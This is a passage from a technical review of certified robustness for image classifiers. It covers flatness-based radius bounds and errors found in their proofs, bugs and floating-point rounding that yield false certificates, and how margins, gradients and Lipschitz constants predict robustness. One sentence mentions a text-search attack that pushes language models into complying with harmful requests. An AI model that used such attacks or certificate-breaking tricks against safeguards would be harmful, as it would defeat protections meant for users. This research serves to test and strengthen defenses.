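The remainder $R$ depends on third derivatives of the loss, which contain products of three features. If every input has length at most 1 and the feature extractor maps a blank input to zero, no feature can exceed $L$. Walter and colleagues use this to limit the remainder to $\Delta^3kmL^3/24$. Replacing $\Delta$ with $L\delta/r$ gives their Proposition 8:

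$$\ell(\xi)-\ell(x)\ \le\ \frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3L^6}{24r^3}\,km.$$

### A radius for the loss

To get a radius, we choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and find the $\delta$ at which the right-hand side reaches it. This $\delta$ is a bound on the loss-change radius, the distance within which the loss rises by no more than $\varepsilon$. The true radius is the distance within which the label stays the same, and the label depends only loosely on the loss.

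With ten classes, a loss below $\ln2\approx0.69$ means the correct class has a probability above 50%, so the predicted label is correct. A loss above $\ln10\approx2.30$ means the correct class has a probability below 10%, so some other class must have a higher probability and the predicted label is wrong. Between those values, the label can be correct or wrong. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.92, and the label is correct if no other class reaches 40% but wrong if one of them has 60%.

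A guarantee about the loss can therefore protect the label if the tolerance is small enough. A picture with a loss of 0.09 keeps its correct label as long as the loss rises by less than 0.60. But the loss can also rise a lot without the label changing, as when the correct class's probability falls from 99% to 60% and the loss rises by 0.50.

### How small the radius is

Lower sharpness gives a larger radius, but only up to a point. At $\kappa=0$ the third-order term remains, and the radius is

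$$\delta=\frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\varepsilon}{km}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For example, with invented values of 10 classes, 512 features, $r=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.69$, the radius is 0.0074 when $L=10$ and 0.000074 when $L=100$. A tenfold increase in $L$ makes this radius a hundred times smaller, but makes the radius from an ordinary Lipschitz certificate only ten times smaller.

These distances assume inputs of length at most 1. A CIFAR-10 picture with values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 55.4, so we have to divide all the pictures by 55.4. Even an unusually smooth feature extractor, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on the original scale, then has $L=55.4$. With zero sharpness and the other values unchanged, its radius is 0.013 after conversion back to the original scale, which is less than a tenth of the usual test size of 36/255.

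An extreme case shows how loose the bound can be. If all the last-layer weights are zero, the network gives every class the same probability for every picture, so its loss never changes and its loss-change radius is infinite. Its relative sharpness is zero, but with $L=10$ the formula certifies a radius of only 0.0074. The formula's limit on the remainder doesn't depend on the weights or the probabilities, so it stays the same even when the actual remainder is zero.

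### How the radius depends on sharpness

If $\kappa$ is so large that the second-order term dominates, we can ignore the third-order term and solve for the radius:

$$\delta\approx\frac rL\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\kappa}}.$$

The radius is then proportional to $\kappa^{-1/2}$, so dividing the sharpness by four doubles the radius. The table gives the solution with both terms for the same illustrative values and $L=10$.

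| Relative sharpness | Radius from Proposition 8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00739 |
| 300 | 0.00728 |
| 10,000 | 0.00493 |
| 100,000 | 0.00184 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00059 |

Between the last two rows, the radius falls by a factor of 3.1, close to $\sqrt{10}$. At the top of the table, sharpness barely affects the radius. Walter and colleagues measured sharpness values up to about 300 at test images on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With these illustrative constants, reducing the sharpness from 300 to zero would enlarge the radius by less than 2%, and a larger $L$ would make the effect smaller. The bound would therefore allow a strong relation between sharpness and stability in such a network without predicting one.

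The published result, Proposition 9, has a different exponent:

$$\delta\ \propto\ \frac{\varepsilon^{1/3}}{L\,\kappa^{1/3}}+\frac{r\,km\,L^2}{\kappa}.$$

The difference comes from a slip in the algebra, in the appendix of the October 2025 preprint. The equation to solve is $a\Delta^3+b\Delta^2=\varepsilon$, with $a=kmL^3/24$ and $b=\kappa/2$. Dividing by $a$ gives

$$\Delta^3+\frac ba\,\Delta^2=\frac{\varepsilon}{a},$$

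but the appendix has $a/b$ in place of $b/a$ and $\varepsilon/b$ in place of $\varepsilon/a$. That puts $\kappa$ in the denominator under a cube root, which is where the exponent of $-1/3$ comes from.

The published formula also conflicts with the limit stated alongside it. Its second term grows without bound as $\kappa$ approaches zero, but Walter and colleagues state, in agreement with Proposition 8, that the radius levels off. The slip does not affect Proposition 8, but it matters for testing the predicted exponent, because a tenfold reduction in sharpness would enlarge the radius by a factor of 2.2 under the published law and 3.2 under the corrected one.

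### Making a network flatter without retraining it

Walter and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and report mainly on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. To change the sharpness, they multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor $s$ between 0.25 and 50, without retraining. A larger $s$ increases $\|w\|^2$, but it also makes the network more confident, and for most images the second effect is much stronger.

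With two classes and a margin of 10, for example, raising $s$ from 0.25 to 1 lowers $s^2$ times the uncertainty term from 0.0088 to 0.00009. But for a picture the classifier is uncertain about, with a margin of 1, raising $s$ from 1 to 2.5 more than doubles the sharpness.

Walter and colleagues then followed the loss along the paths of a deliberately weak attack. The attack took 25 steps of 0.001 in L2, so it moved each picture by at most 0.025, and the original network still classified 90.33% of the test pictures correctly afterwards. The larger the scaling factor, the less the loss rose between the start and the end of the path. For one example picture, the loss rose steadily from the first step at $s=0.5$, while at $s=50$ it stayed almost constant and then rose sharply. They call the flat stretch a basin.

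Scaling all the scores doesn't change any labels, so every scaled network has the same true radius as the original, as long as the last layer has no bias terms. The experiment therefore shows how flatness affects the stability of the loss, but it can't show an effect on the true radius.

Suppose there are two classes, and the margin for a picture falls linearly from 10 at the picture itself to zero at a distance of 0.07. With a tolerance of 0.1, the loss-change radius is 0.024 at $s=0.25$, 0.054 at $s=1$ and 0.0697 at $s=50$. The true radius is 0.07 in all three cases. Scaling up the scores increases the loss-change radius towards the true radius, but not past it.

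Scaling can also make an attack fail on a network that is still vulnerable. Walter and colleagues attacked scaled versions of ResNet-18 with ten steps of PGD at an L-infinity size of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0% at $s=1$. At $s=100$ it was 93%, the same as on unaltered pictures. But the adversarial examples found at $s=1$ had a 100% success rate against every scaled network, so the scaled networks were just as vulnerable. PGD failed because a very confident network's loss has almost no gradient to follow. Walter and colleagues call this gradient masking and do not count it as robustness.

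Another test avoids the scaling problem by comparing different pictures in the same unscaled network. Pictures with lower sharpness tended to have wider basins, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. This is better evidence that sharpness is related to stability, but the network's confidence could explain the correlation. A picture with a large margin has low sharpness, and its loss also takes longer to rise as the margin shrinks. The test doesn't show whether sharpness predicts anything beyond what the margin already predicts.

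### Flat regions with wrong answers

The same authors had already found a reason to doubt that flatness indicates a correct answer. In *The Uncanny Valley*, which contains an earlier version of the bound, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) measured sharpness at each step of a PGD attack with an L-infinity size of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the images through a sharp region and into a flat one where the network was confidently wrong. They named this flat region the uncanny valley.

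The formula for relative sharpness explains the pattern. Suppose there are two classes, and an attack lowers the correct class's probability from 99% to 50% and then to 1%. The uncertainty term rises from 0.02 to 0.5, then falls back to 0.02. The ridge is at the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered pictures were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in very flat ones.

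Adversarial training moved the flat region further away. For networks trained against perturbations larger than 5/255, an attack of size 12/255 left the pictures in sharp regions. The pictures reached the flat region only when Walter and colleagues used 50 steps and a size of 24/255. Walter and colleagues also tested three language models with an attack that searches for text to make a model comply with harmful requests. On average, Vicuna moved slowly into flatter regions, Guanaco did so less clearly, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp ones. All three showed the pattern on some individual prompts.

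These measurements cover only the last layer. Walter and colleagues justify this by showing that, in a ReLU network, all curvature originates in the loss and passes backwards through the layers, so if the last layer's Hessian is exactly zero, the earlier ones are too. This argument leaves out the points where a ReLU switches on or off, which is where the network's slope changes. It also doesn't imply that low sharpness in the last layer means low sharpness elsewhere, because the weights can amplify the curvature on the way back. In a WideResNet, sharpness rose and fell in the same way in the last layer and the four before it, but it peaked at about 40 in the last layer and at more than 1,000 in the earliest of the four.

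Adversarial examples end up in unusually flat regions, so sharpness might help to detect them. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a single threshold on sharpness separated unaltered pictures from attacked ones with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew the threshold could probably avoid detection by stopping the attack earlier, since it passes through a range of sharpness values before reaching the flat region.

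Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness protects only locally. It keeps the loss stable in a basin around each picture, but the basins are too small for practical robustness, and flatness gives no information about the region outside them. They argue that measures based on the trace mix two properties, the stability of the features and the confidence of the last layer, and that a useful measure must separate them.

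Their test of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 supports this. Its basins were about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's, but its Hessian trace was slightly higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. If lower sharpness explained the wider basins, the trace would have to be about 400 times lower under the square-root law. Walter and colleagues attribute the similar traces to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence, which raises its sharpness. The wider basins must then come from something else, such as features that change more slowly with the input.

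## Can a loose bound also be wrong?

A loose bound is informative only if it is valid. If its proof fails, the radius is not guaranteed, and the formula is no longer evidence about what makes a network robust. This is true even of a very small radius, however cautious it looks.

Looseness makes errors harder to notice. Suppose a correct proof would certify a radius of 0.001 at an input whose true radius is 0.1. A mistake that makes every certificate 50 times too large raises the certified radius to 0.05, and no attack can disprove it because no adversarial example exists within that distance. On a network whose correct certificates are loose by only a factor of 2, the same mistake produces certified radii 25 times the true radius, which an attack could expose.

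### The slope missing from the flatness bound

For a network at a minimum of the loss, Walter and colleagues dropped the slope term, $\Delta\|w\|\|\nabla_w\ell\|$, from their flatness bound and kept the curvature term, $\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa$. Opazo shows that dropping the slope term is invalid.

Training minimises the average loss over the data. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of single examples can be large and cancel out. A certificate is for one picture, so it must use that picture's own gradient. With cross-entropy this gradient is never zero at finite weights (unless all the features are zero), because the correct class's probability can always move closer to 1.

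Opazo's counterexample is small enough to check by hand. A classifier takes one number $x$ as its input and only feature, and gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of $wx$. All three training examples have $x=1$, but two are labelled 1 and one is labelled 0. The average loss is lowest when class 1 has probability 2/3, which requires $w=\ln2\approx0.693$. The slope of the loss with respect to class 1's score is then $-1/3$ for each example labelled 1 and $+2/3$ for the example labelled 0, so the three slopes sum to zero.

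When $x$ changes from 1 to 0.99 for an example labelled 1, the score falls by 0.0069 and the loss rises by about a third of that, 0.00232. The published formula allows a rise of only 0.000011, so the actual rise is over 210 times the limit. With the slope term restored, the formula would allow a rise of 0.0033.

The claimed radius is wrong too. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.030, but the loss has already risen by 0.0001 at a distance of 0.00043. The label doesn't change until $x$ reaches zero, so the example disproves only the guarantee about the loss.

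A larger constant in front of the curvature term can't fix the formula. The slope term shrinks in proportion to the distance $\delta$, while the other terms shrink like $\delta^2$ and $\delta^3$, so the slope dominates when $\delta$ is small. The formula is therefore least reliable for the smallest changes, where a certificate would seem safest. If $x$ changes by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the formula's limit is over 2,000 times too low.

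### A remainder that ignores the weights

The limit on the third-order remainder is also wrong, so restoring the slope term is not enough to fix the bound. The expansion changes the last-layer weights by an amount proportional to $\|w\|$, so the remainder can grow with the cube of $\|w\|$, but the published limit, $\Delta^3kmL^3/24$, does not contain $\|w\|$.

Suppose a classifier uses its two inputs directly as features, and the score of class 1 exceeds that of class 0 by 10,000 times the first feature. At $(0.01,\,0.99)$ the margin is 100, so the network gives class 1 a probability of almost 1, and the slope and sharpness are practically zero. Moving by 0.02 to $(-0.01,\,0.99)$ changes the label and raises the loss to 100. The published formula limits the rise to about 0.0000014, even with the slope term restored, so both the loss bound and the label guarantee fail.

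### Changing the sharpness without changing a prediction

Opazo identifies a different defect in the measure of sharpness. Adding the same vector to every class's row of weights changes all the scores by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so every probability stays the same. The Hessian trace doesn't change either, but relative sharpness also contains the sum of the squared weights, which grows without limit as the added vector grows. In the three-example classifier, adding 10 to both weights turns $(0,\,0.693)$ into $(10,\,10.693)$ and makes the relative sharpness 446 times as large.

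Relative sharpness fails the invariance test because rewriting a network's weights can make the certified radius arbitrarily small, even when the network behaves exactly as before. This defect alone cannot make a certificate false, since higher sharpness gives a smaller certified radius.

Subtracting the average class row from every row removes the ambiguity and gives the lowest sharpness of any equivalent set of weights. On five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the uncorrected measure was initially 10% to 12% higher than the corrected one, and the difference shrank during training, so the effect on ordinary networks can be small. But another standard convention, which sets one class's weights to zero, doubles the measure on average.

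The defect matters more when researchers use the measure in training, as Ting Han and colleagues did in 2025 to test whether flatness causes generalization. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions but a hundredfold difference in the uncorrected measure, and trained both networks in each pair for the same single step. Afterward, the two networks' predictions differed in every pair. In the five pairs of fully trained ResNets, at least one class probability differed by 0.99 or more. With the corrected measure, the two networks' predictions still matched to within rounding error.

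### A bound that keeps the slope

Opazo also derives a valid bound. Let $d$ be a change in the features $\phi$, $g$ the gradient of the loss in the features, and $D$ the largest distance between any two classes' rows of weights. Then

$$\ell(\phi+d)-\ell(\phi)\ \le\ \|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2.$$

The curvature of the loss in any direction is the variance of the class weights in that direction, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. A variance cannot exceed a quarter of the squared range, so the curvature is at most $D^2/4$ everywhere. This limit holds along the whole path, so the bound needs no third-order remainder. It also doesn't require the network to be at a minimum.

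Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance $\varepsilon$ gives a certified radius in feature space:

$$\rho=\frac{2\varepsilon}{\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+D^2\varepsilon/2}}.$$

This is the earlier second-order formula with the tolerance in place of the margin and $K=D^2/4$. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant $L$, the radius for the picture is $\rho/L$. In the three-example classifier, the new bound limits the rise in loss to 0.0023165, and the loss rises by 0.0023158.

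Opazo tested the bound on the five ResNets, using 2,048 test images for each and changing the features in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The table gives the size of the change as a fraction of the feature vector's length. The ratios are medians.

| Size of change | Pictures whose loss rose by more than the curvature term | Slope term ÷ curvature term | New bound ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
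| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The new bound held in every test. It is almost exact for tiny changes, where the slope determines the result. For larger changes it becomes loose, because its curvature term assumes the two classes with the most different weights each have a probability of 50%, and the loss curves far less when the network is confident.

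The comparison in the table leaves out the published formula's third-order term. With 10 classes, 512 features and $L=10$, that term alone allows the loss to rise by 0.21 at a change of 0.01, so a test of the full formula might have found no violation despite the missing slope.

These are also changes to features, and there may be no small change to a picture that produces them. A certificate for pictures would be looser because it would depend on the feature extractor's loose Lipschitz bound.

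### What is left of the flatness claim

The new bound depends on the slope of the loss at the picture and on $D$, which is the same for every picture, but not on relative sharpness. The claim that lower sharpness guarantees a larger radius therefore has no valid proof at present. Neither does the predicted exponent, whether $-1/3$ as published or $-1/2$ after correcting the algebra.

Walter and colleagues' measurements don't depend on the proof, but the slope of the loss could explain the wider basins at low sharpness just as well as the curvature. With two classes, raising the correct class's probability from 99% to 99.9% reduces both the slope of the loss with respect to the scores and the uncertainty term in the sharpness to about a tenth. Scaling up the last layer also changes both at once, so their effects can't be separated in that experiment.

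Slope and sharpness diverge when the network is confidently wrong, because the slope depends on the correct label and is then close to its maximum. Walter and colleagues concluded that flatness protects only locally and doesn't show that an answer is correct. That conclusion rests on measurements and still holds. They do not appear to have replied publicly to Opazo's paper, which came out in September 2026.

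### Norms that come out too small

A program can issue false certificates even when the theorem behind it is correct. Lipschitz certificates usually rely on the spectral norms of the layers, which programs have to approximate. The usual method for a matrix $M$ is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $M^{\top}M$ to turn it towards the direction that $M$ stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which $M$ stretches the final vector. The matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate is never too high and usually a little too low.

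A matrix that stretches one coordinate by 10 and the other by 9 has a spectral norm of 10. Starting from $(1,1)$, the power-iteration estimate of that norm is 9.51, and after one step it is 9.62. If the same error of about 4% occurs in ten layers, the product of the estimates is about a third too small and the certified radius is 48% too large. Starting from $(0,1)$, the estimate stays at 9 no matter how many steps are run.

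Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces $M$ with $M^{\top}M$ several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further roots to undo the repeated squaring. For the same matrix, the estimates are 13.5, 11.3, 10.5 and 10.1. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but the certificate remains valid.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found worse errors in the published code for GloRo, the training method with a "not certified" class. They trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but a bug in the power iteration made the program compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The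 program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

Another bug made the program certify the answer at any radius when all the scores were equal, although the slightest change could break the tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

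### Testing a certifier and proving it correct

The simplest check is to attack the network inside the certified radius. One successful attack refutes the certificate, but a failed attack is weak evidence when the bound is loose, so it helps to test cases where a correct bound would be nearly exact. It also helps to rewrite the weights without changing the network's function, as Tobler and colleagues did. The true radius stays the same, so a claimed radius that keeps growing must eventually exceed it.

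Tests can still miss errors, so Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a mathematical specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, almost the same as the 95.76% for the unverified code. The share of images that withstood several attacks was only 1.72 points higher.

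The proof assumes that the network calculates with real numbers, but in practice networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. A certifier can therefore give a wrong result because of errors in its own arithmetic or because the network's arithmetic differs from what the proof assumes.

### Rounding inside the certified radius

The rounding attack by Jin and colleagues exploits the certifier's floating-point arithmetic. It moves towards the decision boundary as far as the computed radius allows, then searches many neighbouring floating-point values for an adversarial example inside the radius. Ordinary attacks miss these examples, some of which are within the radius by a margin that shows only in the 13th decimal place. The attack worked on trained models as well as random linear classifiers. With perturbations measured in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, it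 succeeded on up to 23% of MNIST images for a linear classifier and up to 15% for a neural network with a conservative certificate.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably solve the problem, because the rounding error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues showed that attacks can still succeed within a radius reduced by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up.

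Rounding in the network needs a different remedy. The looseness of a Lipschitz certificate does not always absorb these small errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the verified certifier and found false certificates for all three of its image networks. With the usual 32-bit numbers, however, they occurred only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3.

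Someone who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a million to the input of every unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases smaller differences before the output layer cancels the addition. Lipschitz constants don't depend on such additions, so the certifier's calculation hardly changed. It still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of them. In similar experiments, 2.5% of the certificates for Fashion MNIST and 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10 were false.

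A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for these errors, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray proves a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius, and requires the margin to exceed the sum of this limit and the Lipschitz bound. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program does not.

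Assuming worst-case rounding errors lowered the share of certified test images from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Running the CIFAR-10 network at higher precision to measure some of the rounding errors, instead of assuming the worst, raised its share to 33.0%.

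## Do the properties that bounds single out predict measured robustness?

The formulas for certified radii contain margins, slopes, Lipschitz constants and curvatures. Researchers have measured these properties on trained networks and compared them with the results of attacks. In some tests, they correlate a property with robustness across inputs or networks, but something else may explain both. In others, they change the property, usually with a training penalty, and then attack the network. These interventions are stronger evidence, although a penalty may also change other properties.

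The largest comparison of networks is by Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023). They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with three architectures and four training methods (one ordinary and three adversarial), and varied six other settings, such as batch size and extra data. They computed each property on the training images and attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD at an L-infinity size of 8/255.

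Kim and colleagues mainly studied the robust generalization gap, which is the accuracy under attack on training images minus that on test images. Some networks classified every training image correctly under attack, but at most 65% of the test images. A small gap doesn't imply robustness, because a network that fails on nearly every image also has almost no gap, so Kim and colleagues also report how each property correlates with accuracy under attack on test images.

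The correlations are Kendall's $\tau$, as in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of generalization measures. The 1,344 networks include ordinary ones with almost no robustness, and some properties may mainly distinguish these networks from the rest.

### Margin

If the margin is a good guide to robustness, inputs with larger margins should be further from the decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each network, it ranked the 10,000 test images by margin and by L-infinity attack radius, then compared the rankings.

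In 30 of the 32 networks, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85. Computing the margin takes one run of the network, which is much less computation than an attack needs. In those 30 networks, a threshold on the margin could correctly flag 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 while wrongly flagging 12% to 33% of the others.

In the other two networks, $\tau$ was only 0.28 and 0.43, and catching 95% of the vulnerable images required flagging about 83% of the others. Both networks were trained with methods that try to enlarge the distance to the boundary directly. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the attack radius from the features, which raised $\tau$ to 0.57 and 0.62. The features therefore contained information about the distance that the margin did not reflect.

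The true radius is the margin divided by the average slope on the way to the nearest boundary point. The margin therefore ranks inputs correctly by radius if the average slope is about the same for every input. For example, two inputs with margins of 2 and 3 have radii of 0.2 and 0.3 if the average slope is 10 for both. If the slope is 30 for the second input, its radius is only 0.1, and the margin ranks the two in the wrong order. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the correlation between margin and radius is high when the feature extractor stretches distances towards the boundary by roughly the same factor everywhere.

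A small Lipschitz constant does not ensure this, because it limits the slope only from above.

These correlations compare images within one network, and they were not higher in more robust networks. A CIFAR-100 network with 19% accuracy under attack had a $\tau$ of 0.83, while a CIFAR-10 network with 68% accuracy under attack had a $\tau$ of 0.73. Raw margins are also a poor basis for comparing networks, because scores have no fixed scale.

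Kim and colleagues measured margins as differences between probabilities, which avoids some of the scaling problem. Networks with larger average margins on unaltered training images tended to have slightly lower robust accuracy on test images ($\tau=-0.14$). When margins were measured on attacked training images, the correlation was 0.60, but a margin that stays large under attack is already close to a direct measurement of robustness.

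Larger margins on attacked training images also correlated with a larger generalization gap ($\tau=0.79$). Networks with high test robustness had an average loss between 0.5 and 1.0 on these images, roughly the loss from giving the correct class a probability of 37% to 61%. Kim and colleagues warn that training for still larger margins may make robustness generalize less well.

### The gradient at the input

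For equal margins, a smaller gradient gives a larger linear estimate of the radius. For L-infinity perturbations, the relevant measure of the gradient's size is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The estimated L-infinity radius therefore depends on image size. Suppose the gradient has $n$ entries of size $1/\sqrt n$. Its L2 norm is 1 for every $n$, but its L1 norm is $\sqrt n$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. The estimated radius is therefore about seven times smaller for the photograph.

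Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the L1 norm grows in this way in many standard architectures before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training, but stronger regularization reduced it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that earlier attempts to improve robustness by penalising the gradient at the input had either not produced significant robustness on complex data sets or not been tested extensively. They also warned that small gradients can be a sign of gradient masking instead of robustness.

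The correlations are weak too. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, a smaller gradient at unaltered training images went with slightly higher robust accuracy on test images ($\tau=-0.17$). But it went with a larger generalization gap ($\tau=-0.42$), and the gradient remained the best predictor of the gap among networks with a similar loss on attacked training images. This may be because a network that fits its training images almost perfectly has a small gradient on them, even if it does poorly on new images.

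### Layer norms and local slopes

The evidence on Lipschitz constants seems contradictory at first. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) emphasised the local constant. It found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart than twice the usual attack size, and proved that, with such a separation, some function with small local Lipschitz constants classifies every attacked image correctly. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) found that reducing the norms of a network's layers did not reliably make the network more robust and could make it less so.

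Both findings can hold because a network can have large layer norms even if its output changes slowly near the data. Liang and Huang proved that a ReLU network's layer norms can be arbitrarily large while its Lipschitz constant is zero. For example, a network might multiply its input by 1,000, apply a ReLU, multiply by $-1{,}000$ and apply another ReLU. Its output is always zero, so its Lipschitz constant is zero even though the product of its layer norms is a million.

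A network with a large global Lipschitz constant can still be robust. Liang and Huang proved that if different classes are more than twice the attack size apart, some neural network classifies every perturbed input correctly, and its global Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large. This is possible because the network can be steep in regions that no perturbed input reaches.

They then applied four penalties or constraints that shrink the layers' weights or norms to four kinds of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They used AutoAttack at an L-infinity size of 1/255 because the networks had almost no accuracy under attacks of 4/255 or 8/255. The table shows accuracy under attack with none of these methods and with each at its strongest setting.

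| Network | None | Weight decay | Limit on L2 norms | Penalty on L1 norms | Penalty on L-infinity norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

The strongest setting lowered robust accuracy in all 16 cases. Some milder settings raised it, for example from 37.0% to 43.2% for ResNet-18 with a looser limit on the L2 norms. Liang and Huang suggest that small norms restrict the network, which then keeps its ordinary accuracy by becoming less smooth locally.

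They also compared networks without modifying them, and found that the layers of adversarially trained networks had norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks, even though the adversarially trained networks were much more robust.

These results do not show that Lipschitz-based training fails. The penalties reduced the norms without rewarding large margins, whereas methods such as GloRo reward a large margin relative to the Lipschitz constant. Also, residual networks such as ResNet-18 normally contain normalisation layers, so reducing the norms does not necessarily reduce the slopes.

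Liang and Huang also attacked a published 1-Lipschitz network with L-infinity perturbations of size 8/255. Its accuracy under this attack was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks at the time, but it had been designed for much smaller L2 perturbations.

The larger comparison supports the distinction between the two quantities. Among the networks of Kim and colleagues, a smaller local Lipschitz estimate went with higher robust accuracy ($\tau=-0.40$), but the product of the layers' spectral norms correlated only weakly with robust accuracy ($\tau=-0.15$). The local estimate therefore ordered about 70% of pairs of networks correctly, and the product about 57%. The comparison somewhat favors the local estimate, because Kim and colleagues used PGD both to compute it and to measure robustness.

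A proved local constant would avoid that overlap. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their proved local bounds also align closely with network robustness.

The most direct attempt to reduce the local Lipschitz constant is the training penalty in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019), which applies to the largest L1 norm of the loss gradient found within the allowed perturbations. The justification is the same as for the local Lipschitz certificate. Xu and colleagues call the property local flatness, meaning flatness of the loss with respect to the input, not the weights.

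On MNIST, with perturbations of 0.3, the penalty raised accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from 2.0% to 96.8%. Standard adversarial training reached 95.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 99.5% with either method.

The effect is large, but the test used one small network design and an easy data set. The program searches for the steepest point and can miss it. All four attacks in the comparison use gradients, so an attack without them would have been a useful check.

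### Sparsity and compressibility

A local proof can ignore any ReLU that stays inactive under small perturbations. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) use this fact to construct a certificate in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*. For each layer, they delete the rows and columns of the weight matrix that belong to these inactive units and compute the norm of what remains. The product of these norms is a local Lipschitz constant.

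In a small MNIST network, at most half of the units in any layer were active on a test image. In typical settings, the resulting local constant is 2 to 3 times smaller than the global one. The advantage shrinks for larger perturbations because they can activate more units.

This gain shows that inactive units make a network easier to certify, but it is not evidence that they make the network more robust.

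*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for a different kind of sparsity and then tests its prediction. In the paper, a network is compressible if a few units or directions account for most of the size of each layer's weights. The bound suggests that such a network should be less robust, because those few directions become very sensitive.

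Suppose the squared weights of a layer add up to 1. If the layer responds equally to 100 directions, it multiplies distances in each by 0.1. If it responds to only one direction, it multiplies distances in that direction by 1. The second layer's spectral norm is ten times as large, and it gives an attacker an obvious direction to exploit.

In experiments on artificial and realistic tasks, more compressible networks were indeed more vulnerable, whether the compressibility came from a penalty, the architecture or the training process. The weakness persisted under adversarial training. So although a few inactive units can help a proof, concentrating weights in a few directions makes a network easier to attack.

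### Curvature in the input

The second-order certificates imply that a small gradient and low curvature are enough for robustness, but not that high curvature is harmful. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived an upper bound on the radius as well as a lower one, assuming that the loss is exactly quadratic near the input.

Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss in the input. The strongest upward curvature is $\nu$, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, and $u$ is the direction in which it occurs, with length 1. In an equivalent form of their result, the smallest label-changing perturbation has a length $r$ with

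$$\frac{2c}{\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+2\nu c}}\ \le\ r\ \le\ \frac{2c}{|g\cdot u|+\sqrt{(g\cdot u)^2+2\nu c}}.$$

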